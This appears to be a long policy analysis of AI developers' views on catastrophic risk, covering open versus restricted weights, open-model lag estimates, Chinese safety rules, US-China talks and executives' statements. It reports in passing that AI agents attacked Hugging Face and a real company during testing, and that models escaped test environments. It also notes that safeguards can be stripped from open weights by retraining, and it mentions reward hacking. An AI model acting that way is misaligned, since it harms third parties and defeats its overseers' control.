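The appeal to incentives is strongest where customers can see the fault and buy from a competitor instead. Customers won't buy an agent that deletes their files. But if someone uses an obedient agent to attack a hospital, the agent has done what its user wanted and the hospital suffers the harm. Liability is meant to cover such cases, but it deters a company only up to what the company could lose, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. Customers also can't reject a model that a company uses only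 in its own laboratory, which is where Zuckerberg himself sees the greatest danger.

Huang's inference that whoever builds an AI system can control it is weak. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Meta had a smaller failure in early August, when its Muse Spark 1.1 model attacked a real company while a firm called Irregular was testing it, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. The months of delay that Zuckerberg cites are evidence that a company can slow down alone, but they did not prevent Meta's model from attacking the company.

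Zuckerberg supports some shared arrangements but rejects a common limit on pace. He calls outside evaluation industry best practice. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, and he thinks an industry-wide version of this process would help. But he argues that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead.

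### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a restricted model can change the model or switch the service off the same day. If it has published the weights, it can remove the download link, but copies will remain on other people's computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

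Users can also remove the safeguards. A chatbot's provider usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and may also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, and can train it further on examples of the answers it used to refuse until it stops refusing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that they need no commercial provider for any of this.

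Finally, once people run an open model on their own computers, neither the developer nor anyone else can see what they do with it. The provider of a restricted model may notice that someone has spent a week asking about hospital networks, and can close the account or call the police.

Restriction doesn't guarantee these advantages. Spies may steal the weights, and users may persuade a hosted model to answer requests it should refuse. Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though they did not prove it and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Even a company that hosts its own model may be unable to see misuse if it protects users' privacy well enough. Zuckerberg wants Meta's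 agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users do, but he also wants developers to help the police find criminals. It is hard to see how Meta could give the police much help with people who use the private mode.

### How many months open models trail

Both sides often appeal to how long the best open-weight models take to match the capabilities of closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that this lag had averaged four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

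For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. To judge whether a model was clearly better, Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated every score. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This test is generous, because a model could pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

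Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Developers of closed models don't always release their best models, and the index can only include models with enough public results.

AISI measured only hacking ability, using cyber tasks and simulated networks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, it found that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten. Its tests measure a skill that could cause a catastrophe more directly than a general index does, but they don't cover biology. A model that can break into a simulated network may also fail against a real one that staff are monitoring.

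The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for general ability. CAISI (2026) tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

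| Estimate | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

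The estimates put the lag at roughly a few months to most of a year, but they don't show whether it is shrinking. Epoch's general figure rose slightly between its two reports, while AISI's figure for hacking fell.

### Why both sides cite the short lag

People who favour restriction find a lag of a few months alarming. AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It says two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. If open models followed at the pace AISI measured, they would match those two between about August and November. That would be too soon for a hospital that takes a year to repair its systems, though not for a bank that takes three months.

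Supporters of open release can use the same figure to argue that restriction achieves little. They judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If criminals will have an equally good open model by the autumn, a company that withholds its own model in the summer prevents only a few months of misuse. Meanwhile, honest users go without the model and may switch to foreign developers' models.

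The second argument is sound for a company publishing a model weaker than one anyone can already download. It fails for the first company to publish at a new level of ability, because nothing equivalent can be downloaded yet. It is also partly circular, since open models' lag behind restricted ones depends on what companies choose to publish. Epoch scored Meta's restricted Muse Spark, released on 8 April, at about 155, and the best restricted model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, at about 158. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have shrunk that day to about 3 points, compared with an average of 8 over the period, although these scores are very uncertain.

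Marginal risk has another weakness as a basis for a shared rule. Suppose ten companies each publish a model in turn, and each model is slightly better than the last at helping a novice grow a pathogen. Every company can truthfully say it added very little, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A standard that compared each release only with the previous one would permit all ten. A shared standard would instead have to compare every release with a fixed baseline, and the companies would have to agree on that baseline.

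### Whether attack or defence gains more

Zuckerberg's claim that everyone becomes safer when everyone has the same tools depends on defenders using them at least as well as attackers. His courtroom example favours the claim because both sides know they are in a dispute and a judge decides between them. An attacker on a computer network chooses when to attack and needs only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety group, makes a similar reply to Delangue in The Next Web. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish models with dangerous capabilities.

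Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment, published on 29 October, that gives this reply some support. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before ordinary users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from a repair and attack people who haven't received it. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published repairs into working attacks for six releases of Firefox. The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Here the days users wait for a repair matter more than the months by which open models trail closed ones. The experiment doesn't show that only an open model could do this, but the provider of a closed one might have refused or noticed.

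Defenders could respond by sending out updates faster, perhaps with AI's help. Zuckerberg expects that AI will eventually make most of the world's code provably secure. That could give defence the advantage in the long run, but until then it doesn't protect anyone running old software.

Zuckerberg also concedes that equal access is not quite enough. He says society must make sure defenders always have more power and resources than attackers, and he would have developers give the government unfinished versions of their models so that it can strengthen vital systems early. This is similar to AISI's idea of preparation time, but Zuckerberg does not want to delay the public release, so defenders would have only the rest of the training period to prepare.

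Zuckerberg's argument is harder to apply to biology, because defenders can't distribute a vaccine the way they distribute a software update. He replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that governments should control physical materials rather than knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases is reasonable when the first accidents are small, but the first case involving a biological weapon could be catastrophic. If an open model had helped cause it, no later change in strategy could recall the copies already downloaded.

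### Whether concentrated power is itself the catastrophe

The strongest answer to the point about irreversibility is that withholding models may also do permanent harm. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep "them for themselves". He suggests that a company whose AI improves itself could get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. It might then outmatch everyone else combined, and nobody would be able to take that power back. On this view, a developer that restricts its model for safety makes the most dangerous outcome more likely.

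People who favour restriction don't dismiss this risk, and Altman has warned of it. The two sides disagree about which risk comes first and which remedy makes the other risk worse. Neither side has much evidence, since no company has yet had the kind of advantage Zuckerberg describes.

Zuckerberg's remedy also depends only partly on open weights. Most of what he promises is broad access, some of it free, to agents that run on Meta's own computers. Users of these agents depend on Meta almost as much as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI. Publishing the weights would reduce that dependence, but it would not give people the computing power to run a very large model or improve it, so a company with both the weights and the data centres would keep most of its advantage. This is why he also wants developers to devote the significant majority of their computing power to serving people rather than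 to recursive self-improvement, and he says Meta has committed to doing so. Companies could adopt that rule whether or not they publish their weights, but outsiders would need some way to check how a company divides its computing power.

### Companies that do both

Some of the largest developers release both open and restricted models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 as a restricted model two days later. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at 150. Google DeepMind published Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, with limits on how people may use it, and keeps its larger Gemini models restricted.

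Meta has changed its position the most. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). A year later, in a letter about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", one of the letter's few remarks on safety (Jackson, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is 'Now in Sight'*, 2025). In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own service. In August it published Muse Glimmer, which it advertised as one of the best models of its size. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it also planned to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

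Zuckerberg wrote in August that Meta would "resume" open releases now that its new AI laboratory is running, which sounds more like an organisational reason than a safety one. Companies may also keep their best models restricted because they can charge for them. Whatever their motives, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published weaker models and kept stronger ones restricted, at least at first. They might therefore accept a rule about how long to wait, or what to test, before publishing a model of a given ability, even if they never agreed on whether openness is safe. Such a rule would be harder to apply to companies that publish their best models, as several Chinese developers do. Existing oversight does not fill that gap. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk and did not yet cover open ones.

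### Whether Meta's leaders are divided

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that sounded much more like Altman than like Zuckerberg. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes it at length. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. He expected AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path".

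In his essay, Zuckerberg also fears that a self-improving system could overpower everyone else, and both men want people rather than AI to direct most of the world's computing power. Wang objects to unconstrained self-improvement, while Zuckerberg would allow a limited amount so that Meta can keep up with its competitors. The day after his essay, Wang added that "this path is not inevitable" and that he was proud of the work he and "Mark" had done on safety, including the delay to Muse. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces this follow-up, in which he also endorsed Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power.

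But Zuckerberg and Wang have conflicting reasons for confidence. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise their own agents, developers will have solved alignment with those people's interests. If Wang is right that AI will soon work faster than people can understand, however, users can tell whether an agent seems helpful but not whether its work is safe. Zuckerberg also thinks that letting an AI system direct its own goals is "not inherently harmful" as long as people keep the balance of power. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's doubt that people could control a vastly more capable system at all, unless other AI systems would control it for them.

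Wang's text therefore shows that the two men see the hazard differently, but not that they disagree about what Meta should do. He did not call for a coordinated slowdown. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he also did not say whether Meta is on the default path. An executive writing in public about his employer has reasons to present a united front, so the follow-up can't rule out a deeper disagreement in private. Even so, both men have publicly endorsed the same delay and the same rule for computing power, despite differing so much about losing control of AI.

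## What AI safety means at Chinese developers

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the precautions they take matter well beyond China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed a pledge on AI safety. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the companies promised "AI safety and security" in the English version but used a single word, *anquan*, for both in the Chinese version.

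### One word for safety and security

People who write about AI in English often use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so translators have to choose. China's main standard for chatbots and similar services has the word in its title, and its drafters translated it as "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety" in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), which explains that the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. The newsletter ChinAI uses "safety/security".

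The larger difficulty is that *anquan* can also mean the political security of the state. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a draft Chinese standard on training data, includes in *anquan* both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule. A company could therefore promise to test its models for *anquan* and mean mostly that they won't embarrass the government, while a foreign reader of the English text might think the promise was about biological weapons.

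Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cited the 2024 pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project thinks this is too hopeful. It points out that the pledge calls for red-teaming, or questioning a model to find dangerous answers, and that Chinese standards use the same term for checking a model's politics. The pledge's wording doesn't show which view is right, because a company could keep the pledge by testing for either kind of danger or both.

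In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched a body that they describe as their counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before safety and has "research network" in place of "association" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### What the state requires

China has no comprehensive AI law, though it has rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. To launch a model legally, a company must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards. The standard that CSET translated supports this filing and registration. It took effect in November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

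The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and update them every month. At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The questions it must answer include some about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to talk about politics. If more than 5 per cent of a source of training data is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. The labels on generated images and videos must also meet national rules.

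The list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power. It also covers separatism, terrorism, obscenity, discrimination, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, infringements of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No item names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although instructions for growing a pathogen might count as promoting terrorism or as other illegal content. An early draft of the technical document behind the standard mentioned long-term risks, including AI deception and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard left them out.

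The pass mark also suits some hazards better than others. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimum of 50 on terrorism would make up 2.5 per cent. If the sample had the same proportions, a model could fail every terrorism question and still pass comfortably. That may be tolerable for rude language, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

In July 2025, China Media Project tested the effect of the content rules by asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but added similar praise. One question is a small test, but the answers suggest that the rules affect models' output, though unevenly.

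Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the standard, and 10 of the 17 signatories of the 2024 pledge contributed to it. Much of these companies' everyday *anquan* work is satisfying a regulator. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, executives had to explain bad grades to one another. Chinese rules may be easier to evade than they look. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter ones while companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

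### What the companies have said and done

Among Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) has publicly done the most about catastrophic risk. It was the only Chinese frontier developer to join an earlier set of international commitments that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had signed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, a model good enough at hacking to find flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

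Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" in a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay in releasing the weights is the best evidence that a Chinese developer will give something up over a catastrophic risk, since Z.ai competes for users by publishing models they can run themselves. But by the end of October the weights were public, and Epoch AI had used the model in its Firefox experiment.

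Moonshot AI took steps to curb offensive hacking with its Kimi models, according to an October 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Another issue that month described DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing its task. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment, but DeepSeek's work on it doesn't show that the company fears losing control of AI, because customers also want agents that don't cheat.

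ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had set up a new safety department by October. Alibaba signed the 2024 pledge and helped to draft the chatbot standard, but both are collective texts. Neither these texts nor the steps taken by DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance show how likely each company thinks a catastrophe is. The companies' work on hacking and faulty agents also isn't evidence of their views on biological weapons.

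Chinese companies' low grades in safety rankings may partly reflect unpublished test results, since a company that reports results to a regulator has less reason to publish them. But their products have also had safety gaps. An evaluation of coding models published in November 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, found that most had no safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which tests frontier models itself, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

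### Loss of control in the joint documents

Besides the 2024 pledge, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, under the country's AI Industry Alliance. The research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had already published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is the Chinese document closest in form to a Western safety framework, but no company has to follow it. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must never allow and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

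The national AI Safety Governance Framework carries more official weight. A technical committee, TC260, writes it under the internet regulator's guidance and has updated it every year since 2024. The framework recognised that advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The 2025 edition also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment welcomed the warning but found the remedy unsatisfying, because the framework only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others.

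The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for developers to slow down. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and warns that its speed and direction might exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and another passage makes promoting innovation the first priority.

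OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dealt with the same hazard in its April 2025 version. The two compare as follows:

| | TC260's framework (preface and principles) | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control | A model that can fully automate AI research |
| What counts as a warning | Signs of self-acceleration, which TC260 says have already appeared | A "critical" capability threshold |
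| The response | Attention and vigilance, with recommended safeguards | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Who can change the text | A state standards committee | OpenAI |

The two texts describe nearly the same danger. OpenAI's is more precise about what the company would do, but OpenAI wrote the rule for itself and can rewrite it. TC260's text uses broader language in its preface, but has separate appendices on grading risks and managing AI agents. The state could turn the TC260 text's recommendations into requirements for every developer in China.

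In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The government is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. In September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. That description broadly fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

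### A different hazard, or a different way to express concern

This record may mean that people in China see the hazard differently. Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable rather than as a possible cause of human extinction. The state think tank that evaluated coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. According to AI Safety in China, the country's revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and its guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping warned of AI "loss of control," his first known use of the phrase about AI. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, it is not clear that he meant misalignment as researchers abroad understand it.

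The other reading is that concern about AI risk is similar in China but reaches companies through the state. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. CNA also points out that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic wants. China relies instead on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. If this reading is right, foreigners who judge Chinese concern by company policies will underestimate it.

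It fits Chinese officials better than it fits the companies. The officials' rules on agents are specific and were written for behaviour that has occurred. Most of what the companies have done concerns hacking, which they have other reasons to address, because a model that attacked Chinese networks would get its developer into serious trouble at home. There is little evidence that companies would delay training a model because they suspected it of hiding its aims. The think tank's ranking predates Xi's speech and the attack on Hugging Face, so official opinion may have changed since.

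Better evidence would come from cases where the two readings predict different behaviour:

- If the regulator has ever refused to let a company launch a model because it failed a test for hacking or loss of control, the state is doing what a Western company's safety framework is supposed to do. If it refuses models only over their content, it isn't.
- The mandatory agent standard might contain a threshold at which developers must stop, with penalties for those who carry on, or it might only ask them to be careful.
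- If Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights on its own initiative, that would suggest concern inside the company. If officials told it to, the concern was theirs.
- Anonymous surveys of Chinese engineers could show whether they worry about misalignment more than their employers' publications suggest.

Whether Chinese developers take catastrophic risk seriously matters less for a common standard than it would if they governed themselves. The government could make a sceptical developer follow a rule on loss of control, just as it makes developers test their models' political output. But foreign developers can't expect to influence Chinese companies much through peer pressure, because those companies answer to the regulator first.

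### Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September argued for pacing and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. It also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese state media replied within two days. China Daily called Altman and Elon Musk's support for the plan a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". A later Global Times investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

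These state newspapers have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the suspicion has some basis. If American developers slow down while their government denies China chips, the United States could keep its lead. Chinese developers would have been more likely to accept that a slowdown was about safety if it had been proposed separately from the export controls.

The papers did not deny that AI could escape human control. China Daily argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day it urged the quick adoption of safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

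Chinese developers released 16 models in one month. An engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. His concern resembles Zuckerberg's fear that a few companies will keep powerful AI to themselves. But this is one employee's opinion, and DeepSeek, which was raising about $12 billion at the time, had commercial reasons to keep going.

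*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a fuller response from senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Like Amodei in June, he compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

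Gao nevertheless wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would cover some of the same systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Pachocki similarly admitted that he can't predict which abilities will appear next. The Chinese experts and the American executives seem to disagree more about whether the rest of the field must slow down, and who decides, than about which systems are dangerous.

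### What the US-China dialogue has produced

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to hold talks on AI safety. After they met again in Washington in September, both governments announced a formal dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' texts. The American text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, but researchers usually mean systems far more capable than people. Under the researchers' definition, an American promise to report "SI incidents" would not cover an attack by today's agents.

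In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement would create "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

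Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on technology exports to China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

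By early December the status of the dialogue and the warning channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had apparently not held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had announced no shared test, threshold or safeguard for developers. Gong suggested they start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each side must report.

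## What company leaders have said about catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

Chinese developers answer first to a regulator, so its rules matter more than their executives' speeches. American developers have worked under far fewer binding rules, so observers have paid close attention to their leaders' statements to predict how they will handle a danger. Five leaders are worth following over time: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Between 2023 and 2026, they changed the remedies they asked for more than their descriptions of the dangers.

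### The extinction statement of May 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, cited "the possibility of existential risk" and suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could audit the largest projects and restrict how companies use the resulting systems.

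The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed later that month. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice such worries. The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it, so people could sign for very different reasons. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, which had published the weights of its image models. Leaders of companies that kept their models' weights secret also signed.

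| Developer | Leaders who signed | Position of its chief in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Proposed that developers slow down together |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim | Backed the direction of Amodei's plan |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati | Agreed that AI development should slow |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz | Favoured more deliberate progress |
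| xAI | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu | Musk agreed that AI development should slow |
| Meta | None | Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown |

The Decoder reported at the time that Meta had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was missing, although the two scientists who shared the Turing Award with him were at the top of the list. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face. Musk is not among the leading signatories either, though two of his xAI co-founders are.

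The signatures predicted the leaders' positions in September 2026 fairly well. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed and later favoured slowing down, while Zuckerberg's company did not take part and he later opposed a common slowdown. Musk is the exception. But this is only a handful of companies, and signing required no sacrifice. The signatures also did not predict Altman's position in 2025, when he argued against one of the stricter forms of regulation.

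### Competition with China in 2025

Early in 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that for the first time a Chinese company could match the engineering of the leading American developers, which "actually worries me", and he called export controls on chips essential. But he also said, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that people were overreacting to DeepSeek.

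Amodei continued to warn about catastrophe. He told the Council that a coming generation of models might let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that then required a doctorate in virology. He thought this could raise the number of people capable of such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he also argued in the New York Times against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and his support for export controls drew a public rebuke from Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

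Altman moved further, telling a US Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval of AI systems in advance, as he understood Europe to be doing, would be disastrous for America. This differed greatly from the inspectorate OpenAI had proposed in 2023, though he could have defended both positions. That proposal exempted models below a high capability threshold, and he may have thought that 2025's models were still below it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) opened by observing how little daily life had changed since computers passed the popular version of the Turing test.

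Zuckerberg wrote only a few words about safety in his letter on superintelligence that summer. Musk still estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

### The warnings of 2026

Amodei returned to the dangers of AI at length in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described the essay as a warning about imminent risks but found its remedies more interesting than its warnings. Amodei didn't conclude that developers needed to slow down until that summer.

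Altman began 2026 more worried about who would control AI than about dangers from the technology itself. In April, his *Our principles* (2026) described a choice about who would hold power in the future. In August he was still warning that a handful of companies or people could control AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported. But in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, he and Pachocki also wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". OpenAI again wanted an international body able to slow AI down.

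Hassabis asked for something similar in July, before Amodei did. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his plan for an American standards body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary. FINRA is the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. According to Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026), Hassabis was worried about cyberattacks and about AI adding to nuclear and biological dangers. He also said nobody knows for certain what will happen next and even experts disagree.

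After Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September, Hassabis wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), that it "points towards the right path forward". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk had also said development needed to slow. Altman welcomed a federal framework but thought OpenAI could start on safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law.

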